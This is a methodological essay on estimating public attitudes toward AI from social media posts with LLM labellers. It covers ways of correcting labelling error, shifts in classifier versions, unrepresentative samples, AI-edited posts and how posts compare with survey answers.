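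Part of that success may come from chance results that did not recur. The second task used 100 pairs of food diaries and counted a result as hacked if the model picked the second day as lower in calories at least 53% of the time. A fair coin would reach that threshold in about 31% of attempts. The method also fails to catch roughly a quarter of the false results, presumably because some biased prompts mislead most models.

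### Combining human and machine labels

The more thorough remedy is to have people label a random sample of the posts and use their labels to correct the machine's total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a simple version. Suppose the true share of worried posts is 20%:

1. The LLM labels all 100,000 posts and marks 24.0% as worried.
2. People label a random 500 of them and mark 103 (20.6%) as worried.
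3. On the same 500 posts, the LLM marked 125 (25.0%) as worried, so it overshot by 4.4 points.
4. Subtracting this error from the LLM's total gives 24.0 − 4.4 = 19.6%.

The margin of error depends mainly on how often the people and the LLM disagree. Suppose they disagree on 62 of the 500 posts, with 42 wrongly flagged and 20 missed. The available estimates then compare as follows:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
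|---|---|---|
| LLM labels alone | 24.0% | ±0.3 points |
| Human labels alone | 20.6% | ±3.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 19.2% | ±4.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 19.6% | ±3.1 points |
| PPI++ | 20.0% | ±2.7 points |

Using the LLM's labels alone gives by far the smallest margin of error, but the true value is well outside it. Rogan–Gladen does worse than human labels alone because it uses the 500 posts only to estimate error rates, not the share of posts that express worry. However, the labelled posts need not be a random sample, so researchers can deliberately include many examples of a rare view. *PPI++* (2023) refines prediction-powered inference by adjusting the weight given to the machine labels, here to about 0.6. This makes the 500 human labels about as precise as 870 would be on their own. A more accurate model would help more. If the people and the LLM disagreed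 on only 20 posts, the margin for ordinary prediction-powered inference would shrink to about 1.8 points.

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced, corrects each post instead of only the total. Researchers can then use the corrected values to compare groups or periods:

1. The LLM labels every post.
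2. The researcher chooses posts for experts to label, at random but with known probabilities. They might choose 1% of ordinary posts and 10% of posts from a small forum.
3. A second program learns from these posts to predict the expert's label from the LLM's label and other facts, such as the forum. It works in rotation, so that no post helps to train the version that predicts its own label.
4. Each post receives the predicted label as its value. If an expert labelled it, the researcher adds (expert label − prediction) / probability of being chosen.
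5. The researcher runs the analysis on these values.

Step 4 can produce values that make no sense for a single post. If the prediction is 0.7, the expert's label is 0 and the post had a 1% chance of being chosen, its value is 0.7 − 70 = −69.3. But the post stands in for about a hundred that no expert read, and the values average out correctly even if the LLM's labels are very poor, because the researcher set each post's chance of being chosen.

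In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, LLM labels that were 90% accurate gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their method, which combines LLM labels with expert labels, restored the proper rate. They also tested it on real collections with 100 expert labels each. In a collection about misinformation, where the LLM was 78% accurate, the typical error in the estimated share was 9.2 percentage points with LLM labels alone, 5.0 with expert labels alone and 4.3 with both. In a collection about toxic posts, where the LLM was 57% accurate, the errors were 34.9, 5.0 and 4.9. The method prevented large errors in both collections, but it was only modestly better than expert labels alone in the first and negligibly better in the second.

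### What the corrections cost

Margins of error that account for labelling errors are wide, so small changes in opinion are hard to detect. Suppose the share of posts expressing worry rises from 20% to 22% in a month, and the uncorrected estimate rises from 24.0% to 25.4%. With 100,000 posts a month, that uncorrected change would be highly significant, but the uncorrected estimate would show an equally significant change if slang had changed and opinion had not. With PPI++ and 500 human labels a month, the margin of error on the change is nearly 4 points, and a researcher would miss the rise about four times in five. Cutting that margin to 2 points would take about 1,800 human labels every month.

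Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off. Design-based supervised learning and a similar method sharply reduced false differences, but their rate of missed real differences was up to 60 percentage points higher than with pooled human and LLM labels. Using 1,000 human labels alone reduced the overall risk of error to about 20%, which was lower on average than with any method that used LLM labels.

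*Language Model Hacking* calls this puzzling, since in theory a correction should usually do better than the human labels it is built on. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) found that it usually does. On average across four collections, both methods came closer to the result from a fully human-labelled collection than human labels alone did. Design-based supervised learning was generally the better method, but on a collection about misinformation it did worse than human labels alone, and the researchers couldn't find out why. Both methods were unstable with fewer than 200 human labels. The blog post also quotes a study by Yang and others, which found that design-based supervised learning needs around 800 to 1,000 human labels in most cases to be worthwhile.

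With a few hundred labels or fewer, researchers may do just as well reporting the human labels alone. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), labelling by hand can also be cheaper for smaller projects.

Both methods also assume the human labels are correct, which is doubtful for ambiguous posts about AI. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) adds a second correction for when an adjudicator has settled only some of the coders' labels, again chosen with known probabilities. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes replacing expert labels with several imperfect measurements.

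The main drawback for a dashboard is that people must keep labelling new posts for as long as it runs. The labelled posts must come from the same population as the posts they correct, so if slang changed in April, 500 labels from January can't correct June's chart. Egami and colleagues list this kind of shift among the limits of their method.

### When the model changes

Changing the classifier can also make opinion appear to shift when it hasn't. Suppose a dashboard switches from the classifier in the first example to a better one, with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. If the true share of worried posts stays at 20%, the reported share falls from 24% to 22%.

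Versions of the same model can differ a good deal in how they score text. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, compared older and newer versions of models in five cases. In all five, the difference in harshness was larger than chance would explain. Some newer versions were harsher and others more lenient, even among one company's models. Agreement scores rose when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, then fell by a larger amount when Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5.

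Operators may not know that a model has changed, because they usually reach it through a company's servers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 such services from 10 providers for over four months. Every hour they sent each service the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible next words. They detected 37 suspected changes at seven providers, 34 of them in open models. The published files of an open model never change, but hosting companies can alter the model or run it differently. They detected no changes in the 19 OpenAI services they followed.

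The test doesn't show whether a change would affect labels. Some changes may be harmless, but others are not. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models for 18 months on one fixed task, predicting an electrical property of materials. On 20 November 2024, a change at OpenAI's end moved one model's typical error by almost half a unit in a day.

Operators can avoid unannounced changes to the classifier by downloading an open model and running it on their own computers. Those who use a company's service can run the classifier on the same few hundred posts every week. Any change in those labels must come from the model or its settings. This check won't detect errors caused by new slang, so they also need fresh posts with human labels. When they switch models, they can relabel the old posts with the new model and recalculate the whole trend.

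## Whose opinions do the posts contain?

Correcting for labelling errors gives a better estimate of the share of posts that express a view, but the people who write those posts are not the whole public. Many people don't use the platform, many users never post, and most of those who do probably don't write about AI. A keyword search misses some of the people who do, and researchers can't collect every post that matches. If the people left out have different views from those included, the estimate will differ from public opinion.

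### From the public to the people who post

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 5,511 American adults between January and June 2026 which platforms they ever use. X and Reddit, the usual sources for studies of AI attitudes, each reach a quarter of adults or fewer:

| US adults | Use Reddit | Use X |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 18% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 40% | 31% |
| Aged 65 and over | 6% | 7% |
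| Men | 27% | 23% |
| Women | 23% | 14% |
| High school education or less | 12% | 14% |
| College graduates | 36% | 22% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 20% | 20% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 32% | 19% |
| Suburban | 29% | 19% |
| Rural | 16% | 14% |

A study of Reddit posts about data centres, for example, includes the opinions of relatively few rural people, although companies build some data centres in the countryside. Worldwide figures can overstate how many people social media covers. According to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), active social media identities equalled 69.9% of the world's population in April 2026, but identities are accounts, and one person can have several.

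Many social media users only read. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found that 49% of adult social media users in the UK post, share or comment (*Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles*, 2026). The figure was 61% in 2024, but Ofcom changed its survey method and calls the trend indicative. It also found that the share of adults worried that their posts could cause them problems later rose from 43% to 49%. If the British rate of posting applied to Americans on X, about 9 in 100 American adults would post, share or comment there.

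Some users post far more often than others. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) cites a Pew finding that the most active 10% of X users post more than five times a day. Suppose that 10 of every 100 users post five times a day and the other 90 post once a week. The 10 busy users then write 350 of the 440 weekly posts, or about 80%. If 30% of the busy users and 60% of the others favour AI, then 57% of users favour it, but only 36% of posts come from users who do.

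Frequent users seem to differ from other users, at least in politics. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020-2024* (2025) reports that casual users disengaged over those years, while the people most hostile to the other party continued to post the most. Twitter's most active users and posters also shifted from mostly Democratic to more Republican. A chart of opinion on Twitter from 2020 to 2024 therefore covers a changing set of people.

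No good current figure seems to exist for the share of users who ever post about AI. Even in ChatGPT's first nine weeks, people who tweeted about it wrote an average of 2.4 tweets each, so a classifier may have only one or two short texts from which to judge a typical person's opinion.

### When sceptics join the conversation

That average comes from Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, who collected 3,793,601 tweets by 1,606,270 users. All the tweets mention ChatGPT by name and date from between its launch on 30 November 2022 and 1 February 2023. They were classified by their attitude to ChatGPT "and its impact", so complaints about wrong answers and fears of losing work both counted as negative.

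The team first tried ready-made sentiment classifiers, which failed its checks, and then used GPT-4o mini as an LLM judge. It developed the prompt on 500 random tweets labelled by three people, whose agreement had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67. One author then labelled a fresh random sample of 500 tweets. The judge matched 87% of those labels, with a kappa of 0.78 and an F1 between 0.85 and 0.87 for each of the three stances. Using a fresh random sample makes this a fairer check than many. But the check relies on one person's labels, and that person used Google Translate for tweets in other languages. About a third of the collection was not in English.

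Overall, 31% of the tweets were positive, 51% neutral and 18% negative. To find out who wrote them, the team had the same model infer each user's occupation from the profile text. They then looked up how much writing, programming and mathematics each occupation requires in O\*NET, a US database of jobs. They could do this for 493,946 users. The main analysis also needed each user's country, which left 312,858, about one in five of those who had tweeted. People who state both a job and a location are probably not typical even of Twitter users.

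Statisticians, information security analysts, programmers and web developers were among the first to tweet about ChatGPT, while technical writers, authors and editors generally started later. People were more likely to post positive tweets if their occupation needed more mathematics, and less likely if it needed more writing. On 10 December, a user tweeted about making a children's book with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and received many hostile replies from writers, editors and art directors.

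Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that the discussion turned more critical mainly because sceptics joined it, while early enthusiasts kept their views. This is a composition change. For example, suppose 1,000 people are posting about ChatGPT and 60% of them are favourable. Another 1,000 people join, of whom 30% are favourable. The total falls to 45%, although nobody has changed their mind. Several other things could produce the same fall:

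| What happened | Original posters at the end | Newcomers | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics join | 1,000, 60% favourable | 1,000, 30% favourable | 45% |
| Original posters change their minds | 1,000, 45% favourable | none | 45% |
| 273 favourable posters lose interest | 727, 45% favourable | none | 45% |
| Some change their minds and some sceptics join | 1,000, 50% favourable | 500, 35% favourable | 45% |

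When nobody leaves, an analyst can split the change into two parts:

change in total = change among original posters + newcomers' share of all posters × (newcomers' level − original posters' final level)

In the last row, the original posters' level falls by 10 points. Newcomers are a third of all posters and are 15 points less favourable than the original posters, which lowers the overall level by another 5. The calculation requires knowing which posts came from the same person, so it can't be done from a dashboard that stores only weekly totals.

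The evidence from the launch is suggestive but doesn't settle which row applies. The team gave each user an average stance from −1 to +1, which was about 0.001 lower for each day later that a user joined. Over nine weeks that is roughly 6 points of net score (or about 3 to 9, since the published figure is rounded). Later arrivals were therefore less favourable, but early users may also have changed their views. A direct test would compare the early and late tweets of people who posted in both periods.

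The occupational pattern is also less consistent than the conclusion implies. With the other skills held constant, programming predicted early arrival but not a positive stance, while mathematics predicted a positive stance and had no clear link to early arrival. Only writing fits the conclusion on both arrival time and stance, and people in writing-heavy jobs posted fewer positive tweets without posting more negative ones. Changes in users' nationality, by contrast, should have made the total more favourable. Users from countries that score high for individualism on a long-standing index of national cultures joined earlier and were more negative, while users from countries such as Brazil and Nigeria arrived later.

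Newcomers still seem a likely cause of much of the change, because early users of a new technology tend to be keen on it. If the original posters were unusually enthusiastic, the later figure of 45% may be closer than the earlier 60% to what the public had thought all along.

### Keywords, forums and missing posts

Two Reddit studies of AI risk differ greatly on what worries people, largely because they took posts from different places. In the first, an analyst searched all of Reddit for 40 terms, including "AI safety", "EU AI Act", "red teaming LLM" and "AI replace jobs". The search returned 7,178 posts from late January to 1 March 2026, and 6,374 remained after the analyst removed off-topic forums. A program grouped the remaining posts by similarity, and 23 of the groups were interpretable. These included groups about jobs, regulation, distrust of AI companies, fake content, technical safety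 and business adoption, and the largest held about 10% of the posts. The posts with the most negative wording concerned immediate problems such as job loss, AI spam and misuse in schools, rather than extinction.

For the second study, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, took 2,428 posts written between 2023 and 2025 from two forums, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. Language models helped to develop 14 themes and gave each post one main theme. Addiction and dependency came first with 15%, followed by relapse and recovery with 13% and existential and related risks with 12%. Adding coping strategies and mental-health harms to the first two brings the group that Zhu and colleagues call "self-regulation difficulties" to 39%. (The published counts imply that these percentages cover about 1,185 posts, roughly half the collection.)

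Compulsive chatbot use is the leading subject in the second study but isn't among the main subjects of the first. Collecting posts from r/ChatbotAddiction will produce many posts about chatbot addiction, and searching for "AI replace jobs" will produce many that express worry about jobs. Adding ten more search terms about schools would make schools look like a larger concern. Neither sample can therefore show how common a worry is among Reddit users, let alone the public. Both are better for showing what forms a worry takes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that anonymity makes people more candid about dependency than they would be in surveys or interviews, but it also means that the posters' age, sex and country are unknown.

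Forum choice also affects studies of AI products. Rahimzadeh and colleagues collected posts from 20 product forums, and 68% came from forums about OpenAI and its products. The share of negative posts rose over time for OpenAI, but for Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, it fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025. A trend line for all the forums combined would mostly follow OpenAI's, and faster growth in Anthropic's forums alone would lower the combined negative share.

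Broad search terms can return more irrelevant posts than relevant ones. For *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for material about health uses of language models, requiring at least one health term and one AI term. The search returned 62,783 items, but a check by GPT-4o mini kept only 21,773, about a third. A post about students "abusing" ChatGPT to write essays could match because drug abuse is a health subject. The team also had to replace "gemini" with "google gemini" to exclude items about astronomy.

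Some relevant posts cannot be collected, whatever the search terms. Rahimzadeh and colleagues dropped about 181,000 of 849,603 posts (21%) because users had deleted them or someone had removed them. Nobody can label the missing posts, and they may differ from the rest. For example, moderators may remove angry posts more often than friendly ones, or advertisements more often than complaints. Zhou and colleagues could not collect TikTok posts from 18 August 2024 onwards because of an internal error in the platform's research service. TikTok was one of their most positive sources, so a trend line combining all sources would probably have dipped that month. They avoided this by plotting each source separately.

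Price also limits collection. In 2024, X's basic tier cost $100 for 10,000 tweets, so the 3.8 million ChatGPT tweets would cost about $38,000 at that rate. The tier's search went back only seven days. Researchers on small budgets therefore have to collect fewer tweets or use narrower searches, and they can't retrieve tweets from an event more than a week after it.

### The same subject on five channels

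Zhou and colleagues compared news articles, research press releases, YouTube videos, TikTok videos and Reddit posts from December 2022 to December 2024. They measured tone with LIWC, a program that counts words from fixed lists and gives a score from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). YouTube and TikTok were the most positive. News was the most negative, though its average was about neutral. Reddit's average was also near neutral, but its scores varied the most. The overall tone became more positive over the two years.

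The risks mentioned also differed by channel. The team had GPT-4o mini check each item for four kinds of risk, and its labels had a macro-F1 of 0.74 compared with human labels on a sample of 100 items. Risks to the quality of information, such as invented facts and fake citations, were mentioned in 79% of news items, 76% of YouTube videos and 57% of press releases, and less often on TikTok and Reddit. Harm to relationships between patients and carers was mentioned in only 3% of TikTok videos and 6% of Reddit posts. Yet the use of chatbots for therapy (27% and 31%) and companionship (23% and 21%) came up more often on those two channels than on any other.

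TikTok and Reddit posts may mention fewer risks because they are short, rather than because their users don't see the risks. The median YouTube transcript had 3,228 words, against 228 for a TikTok video and 297 for a Reddit post, and a long text has many more chances to mention a risk in passing. Counting mentions per thousand words, or checking whether a risk is the main point of the item, would make the comparison fairer. A cheerful tone also doesn't rule out mentions of risk, since YouTube videos were among the most cheerful items and still mentioned information risks about as often as the news did.

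A combined result for all five channels would depend heavily on how many items came from each. Reddit supplied 55% of the collection and news 10%. Doubling the number of news items would lower the average tone, even if nobody changed what they wrote.

### Counting posts, people or views

A dashboard can count each post once, count each person once, or weight each post by how many people saw it. These methods can give very different results because attention is uneven. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) describes a panel of 1,000 X authors with a median of 133 followers and a mean of 14,385. The median numbers of likes and reposts on their posts were both zero.

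Suppose a collection has 1,000 posts. 990 of them get 100 views each, and 60% of those favour AI. The other ten get 100,000 views each, and two of those favour AI. Overall, 60% of the posts are favourable, but they receive only 24% of the views. If one more of the ten popular posts favoured AI, that share of views would rise to 33%, so a weekly chart weighted by views would swing with the opinions of a few popular accounts.

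Of these counts, the share of people is the closest to a poll of those who post. The share of views measures what readers come across, which is useful for studying influence, but readers may disagree with what they see.

Automated accounts and organised campaigns distort results most when posts are scarce. The data-centre study of Reddit kept only about nine posts a week, so ten coordinated posts would have roughly doubled the total for a typical week. A filter can remove some of these accounts. *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) used a language model to read each X profile and decide whether it belonged to a real person or to something else, such as a company, a bot or a parody account. It also let each user enter the sample only once in 30 days, however often they posted.

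These filters can't screen out a campaign by real people. If a trade association asks its members to post against an AI law, the profiles are genuine and the members may believe what they post. Counting each person once limits the effect, and grouping near-identical texts can reveal a shared script. An analyst should then report totals with and without the campaign, because the posts express real opinions but come from people who wouldn't otherwise have posted.

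### Posts that AI has written or polished

A post can also misrepresent its author's opinion. Many people now ask a language model to draft or improve their posts, and the result may be more favourable or more hostile than their own view. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a tool for improving posts, which it withdrew in 2026.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such editing changes the opinion expressed. The researchers gave nine models human-written arguments and tweets on 13 contested topics, such as gun control, abortion and atheism, and asked them to draft or improve social media posts while preserving the author's voice and meaning. Five classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers compared the scores before and after editing.

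All nine models shifted opinions in a consistent direction on most topics. When it improved tweets, Google's Gemma 3 12B pushed them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it pushed towards "against". Models from different companies produced similar shifts. The shifts correlated moderately (0.41) with the opinions the models gave when asked directly, so an analyst couldn't reliably predict from a model's own answers how it would shift opinions when editing.

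AI was not among the 13 topics, so the experiment does not show whether editing makes posts more favourable to AI. An invented example from the study illustrates the possible effect. A user writes that AI "might be a useful tool" for teaching, and the edited version urges everyone to "embrace" it. A classifier that labels the edited post "strongly favourable" is correct, and ordinary validation against human coders would find no error.

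The main results cover only edited posts that stayed on the same side as the original, so the shifts in them wouldn't by themselves change a simple count of posts for and against. The shifts matter more when a chart shows strength of feeling or has a neutral category, because a slight shift can move a hesitant post out of neutral.

Editing might also change what people really think, if they adjust to the posts they read. Tsirtsis and colleagues explored this with a mathematical model. In its simplest form, the editor turns an opinion *x* into

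*y* = *m* × *x* + (1 − *m*) × *ν*

where *ν* is the opinion towards which the editor pulls and *m* is how much of the original survives. Each person's next opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion and the edited opinions of the people they follow. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, the editor pulls towards 1 with *m* = 0.9, and people give 20% of the weight to their starting opinion. One round of editing turns 0.5 into 0.55. After many rounds, people's own opinions settle at about 0.64 and their edited posts at about 0.68. This is a result about an idealised network in which everyone uses the same editor, but the team's simulations on real network data also amplified the initial push. If something like it happened in practice, a rising chart would partly reflect a real change of opinion that the editing tool had caused.

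### Reweighting to match the population

Pollsters have long adjusted unbalanced samples by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. Suppose 80% of a sample of posters are under 50, and 60% of these younger posters favour AI, compared with 30% of the older ones. Overall, 54% of the sample favours AI. If half of all adults are under 50, weighting the two groups equally gives an estimate of 45%.

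Social media profiles rarely state a person's age, income or past vote, so Cerina's method, PoSSUM, has a language model infer them. Cerina tested it on X during the 2024 US presidential election:

1. Search X for recent tweets, half of the search allowance going to political terms and half to trending topics, so that people who rarely discuss politics can enter the sample.
2. Discard accounts that don't seem to belong to real people in the US, and those without a stated location.
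3. Have GPT-4o estimate each user's sex, age, income, ethnicity and 2020 vote, and keep the user only if their group still has room in a quota based on the population.
4. Collect more of the user's recent tweets and have GPT-4o infer how they will vote, as if they had answered a poll.
5. Fit a statistical model that estimates voting intentions for each combination of characteristics in each state. Small groups borrow information from similar ones.
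6. Weight each group by its size in the population.

The final poll included about 1,050 users. It gave Trump a 65% chance of winning and picked the right winner in Washington, D.C. and every state except Nevada. GPT-4o's training had ended in October 2023, so it couldn't have memorised the result.

The method did less well at estimating margins. Its typical error in the gap between the two main parties was 7.3 points across all contests and about 3 points in the seven swing states. Its 90% intervals contained the true margin only 61% of the time. On average, its estimates were 2.6 points too unfavourable to Trump. In the states each pollster covered, the method's typical error was 1.1 points smaller than YouGov's and 2.2 points larger than AtlasIntel's, so it was about as accurate as an ordinary poll.

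Much of that accuracy probably came from the 2020 election. Only six states changed hands in 2024, so repeating the 2020 winners would have got 45 of the 51 right. PoSSUM used past votes in its quotas and its final model, and past state results in some of its prompts. No country has held an election on AI, so there is no equivalent data on attitudes to it. An analyst could still weight by age or education, but these may predict opinions about AI much less well than a past vote predicts the next one.

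The method was weakest at detecting change in particular groups. Polls showed Hispanic voters moving about 19 points towards the Republicans since 2020, while PoSSUM showed a move of 1 point. Cerina suspects that GPT-4o relied on stereotypes and labelled some right-leaning Hispanic users as white. Similar errors could affect estimates of attitudes to AI. If a model labels everyone who is enthusiastic about chatbots as young, it will misclassify enthusiastic pensioners, and reweighting will then exaggerate the difference between generations.

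Cerina also tested whether the estimates rose and fell with the polling average across five polls. Nationally, the estimated probability that the two moved together at all was 18%, but the same probability for YouGov's polls was only 38%, so the test was probably too noisy to be informative. A method meant for dashboards needs to pass a better version of this test, because dashboards are mainly for detecting change.

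Even with perfect information about users, weighting couldn't fully correct the estimate, because it treats the older people who post as representative of all older people. In the example above, if 30% of older posters favoured AI but only 20% of other older people did, the reweighted total would still be too high, and researchers couldn't detect the error from the posts alone.

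## Do people's posts match what they tell surveys?

Reweighting can make a sample of people who post online resemble the population in age or education, but it can't show whether their posts reflect what they think. Researchers can check that by surveying the people who wrote them. There seems to be no such study about AI, so the evidence comes from elections, the pandemic and the economy.

### The same people in a survey and on Twitter

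*(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compared the survey answers and tweets of 1,129 Americans. The answers came from an online survey about the pandemic and US politics, with about 20,000 respondents in each round. Between April 2020 and February 2021, the researchers asked respondents for their Twitter handles, and about 14% gave one. After discarding doubtful handles, such as @john and @Google, the researchers had 15,160 left, of which 7,943 had tweeted at least once.

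They turned the survey answers into stances on four targets:

| Target | For | Against | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | voted or would vote for Trump (32%) | voted or would vote for Biden (60%) | unsure (8%) |
| Face masks | followed mask advice closely (66%) | called masks ineffective, or followed the advice "not at all closely" (15%) | other answers (18%) |
| Lockdowns | strongly approved of four restrictions, on average (60%) | strongly disapproved, on average (3%) | in between (37%) |
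| Covid-19 vaccines | vaccinated, or extremely likely to be (43%) | extremely unlikely to be vaccinated (14%) | in between (44%) |

The team then searched these people's tweets for keywords related to each target. They sampled 1,372 tweets, evenly across the three stances and across low, moderate and high levels of tweeting, so that the busiest users wouldn't dominate.

Five of the researchers labelled the tweets themselves, partly to protect the respondents' privacy. Two labelled each tweet and a third settled disagreements. They judged whether the author, not just the tweet, was for, against or neutral, and rated their confidence. They were supposed to choose "very confident" only when the tweet stated a position outright. Otherwise they inferred one, and the instructions allowed them to infer that someone who supported masks also supported vaccines.

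When both coders were very confident, they agreed on almost every tweet. When only one was, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.7 and 0.9. Neither was very confident about 61% of the lockdown tweets, and alpha for those was 0.40. About 6% of the lockdown tweets mentioned homeschooling. Most of these came from exhausted parents, many of whom still thought lockdowns were necessary. Posts about AI could easily cause the same difficulty, since an office worker who complains about a chatbot may or may not want the government to regulate it.

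### Where the tweets and the answers differed

For the comparison with the survey, the team dropped tweets on which either coder was "not at all" confident. Some labels matched the survey well. When people said in the survey that they supported masks, vaccines or lockdowns, or opposed Trump or lockdowns, the coders almost always gave them the same label based on their tweets. Excluding neutral answers, more than 90% of the people whom the coders labelled as against masks, vaccines or lockdowns, or for Trump, had said the same in the survey.

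However, the coders almost never recognised people who gave neutral survey answers (recall was close to 0% on all four targets), because they mostly used "neutral" for tweets that gave no sign of a position. On vaccines, 44% of respondents were neutral, so a chart built from these labels would have missed the largest group.

Some people's tweets also seemed to contradict their survey answers. Again leaving neutral answers aside, about 30% of people whose tweets seemed pro-vaccine or pro-mask had given an anti-vaccine or anti-mask answer in the survey. About 25% of those whose tweets seemed anti-Trump had said they supported him.

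These percentages depend on the team's sample, which had about as many opponents of vaccines as supporters, although supporters outnumbered opponents three to one in the survey. Suppose the sample had 100 of each and the coders labelled all the supporters correctly. If 30% of their "for" labels were wrong, they must have labelled about 43 of the 100 opponents as supporters. At that rate, in a group with the survey's mix of 43 supporters to 14 opponents, they would mislabel 6 of the opponents. Only 12% of the "for" labels would then be wrong, but support among people who took a side would appear to be 86% when it was 75%.

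### Three explanations

Joseph and colleagues consider three causes: timing, a difference in what surveys and tweets measure, and errors on both sides.

Timing clearly affected how well tweets matched survey answers. Most of the survey answers about masks date from May and June 2020, while most of the tweets came from July onwards, when masks had become a partisan issue. Most of the vaccine tweets were about people getting vaccinated. If someone told the survey in the summer that they were extremely unlikely to be vaccinated, then changed their mind and tweeted about their injection in the winter, the survey answer and the label would both be correct even though they didn't match.

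The researchers checked whether the passage of time could explain the whole gap. Many people had taken the survey more than once, so the researchers could see how often answers changed over a given period. If the gap came only from people changing their minds, a tweet and a survey answer two months apart should agree about as often as two survey answers two months apart. Agreement fell over time in both comparisons, but two survey answers agreed substantially more often than a tweet and a survey answer, whatever the interval. Part of that difference may come from neutral answers, if the comparison included them, since the coders hardly ever labelled anyone neutral.

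Surveys and tweets also measure different things. Survey respondents answer a researcher's question whether or not they have thought about it, while people who tweet choose the subject and the moment, often during an event such as an election or a vaccination drive. The team suspects that people mostly tweet once they have made up their minds, so the survey recorded doubts that people hadn't tweeted. The survey also asked about people's own plans to be vaccinated, and someone could be glad that vaccines exist without wanting one.

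Social pressure may have contributed to these mismatches. Where the labels and the survey disagreed, the tweets consistently looked more liberal, against Trump and in favor of masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Twitter's users leaned left at the time, and the researchers think this may have affected which opinions people were willing to express there.

Errors in both the survey data and the coding of posts probably explain some of the remaining mismatches between posts and survey answers. Some respondents may have given a handle that wasn't theirs. The survey measure of support for masks combined beliefs with behaviour, so it may have misclassified people who approved of masks but didn't wear one. The coders sometimes had to guess from little evidence.

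### Right about the text, wrong about the person

A human label can describe a post correctly but misstate its author's attitude. Two careful coders would agree that "Everyone please get your shot!" favours vaccines, and an LLM judge that gave the same label would score well in ordinary validation. If the author had privately decided against vaccination, having more people code the post would not reveal it.

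In *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish a stance, which is usually a public statement, from an attitude, which is a private evaluation. The two are related, but people may have reasons to express a stance that differs from their attitude.

Social media users surveyed in *Silence and Noise* (2026) agreed on average that their public posts differed from their private beliefs and that they felt some pressure to conform. About 29% said they amplified their true opinions online. These are self-reports, so they are better evidence that posts and beliefs differ than of how much they differ.

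If people who think they are in the minority stay silent, a forum will look more united than it is. Suppose 60% of a forum's members favour faster AI development and 40% oppose it. If half of the majority but only a quarter of the minority post, 30 of every 100 members post in favour and 10 post against. Even a perfect classifier would report 75% support. The missing opinions can't be recovered from posts, so *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) surveyed members of Reddit communities about which views they would be willing to share there.

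### Do the totals move together?

A dashboard that misjudged many individuals might still be useful if its trends matched those in the polls. In *From Tweets to Polls*, O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010) found early evidence that this could work. They collected a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009, selected those containing a word such as "jobs", and checked each one against a list of about 2,800 positive and negative words. For each day, they divided the number of tweets with a positive word by the number with a negative word, then averaged this ratio over several weeks.

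The ratio for "jobs", averaged over 15 days, had a correlation of 0.73 with Gallup's daily poll of confidence in the economy. Averaged over 30 days, it had a correlation of 0.64 with the University of Michigan's monthly index of consumer sentiment when the tweets were compared with survey results from 50 days later. The ratio for "obama" had a correlation of 0.73 with the president's approval rating in 2009.

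Other results were much weaker. The correlation with Gallup's poll was 0.10 for "job" and 0.07 for "economy". The "obama" ratio barely correlated with polls of the 2008 election (−0.08). The number of tweets mentioning "mccain", Obama's opponent, rose and fell with support for Obama (0.74), perhaps because most election news that year was good for Obama. Gallup's past figures alone predicted its results a month ahead with a correlation of 0.80, and adding the tweets raised this only to 0.81.

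O'Connor and colleagues knew that their word list made many mistakes. For example, it counted "will" as positive, as in a strong will, even when it only marked the future tense. They argued that such errors would cancel out over many tweets, except for errors linked to something relevant, such as a dialect. *SURGE* (2026), which presents a collection of sentiment trends from posts about events, shows that averaging LLM labels over more posts also reduces the random error but leaves any consistent bias.

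### How the match with consumer confidence broke down

Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues, in *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy* (2019), investigated why posts no longer matched the Michigan index in later data. They first reproduced the earlier match, with a correlation of 0.65 for 2008 and 2009, and then changed one step of the analysis at a time.

Conrad and colleagues' most striking change was to the formula. O'Connor and colleagues had divided the number of positive tweets by the number of negative ones. Conrad and colleagues instead calculated a net score, subtracting negative tweets from positive ones and dividing by the total. The correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.00, although either formula would seem reasonable.

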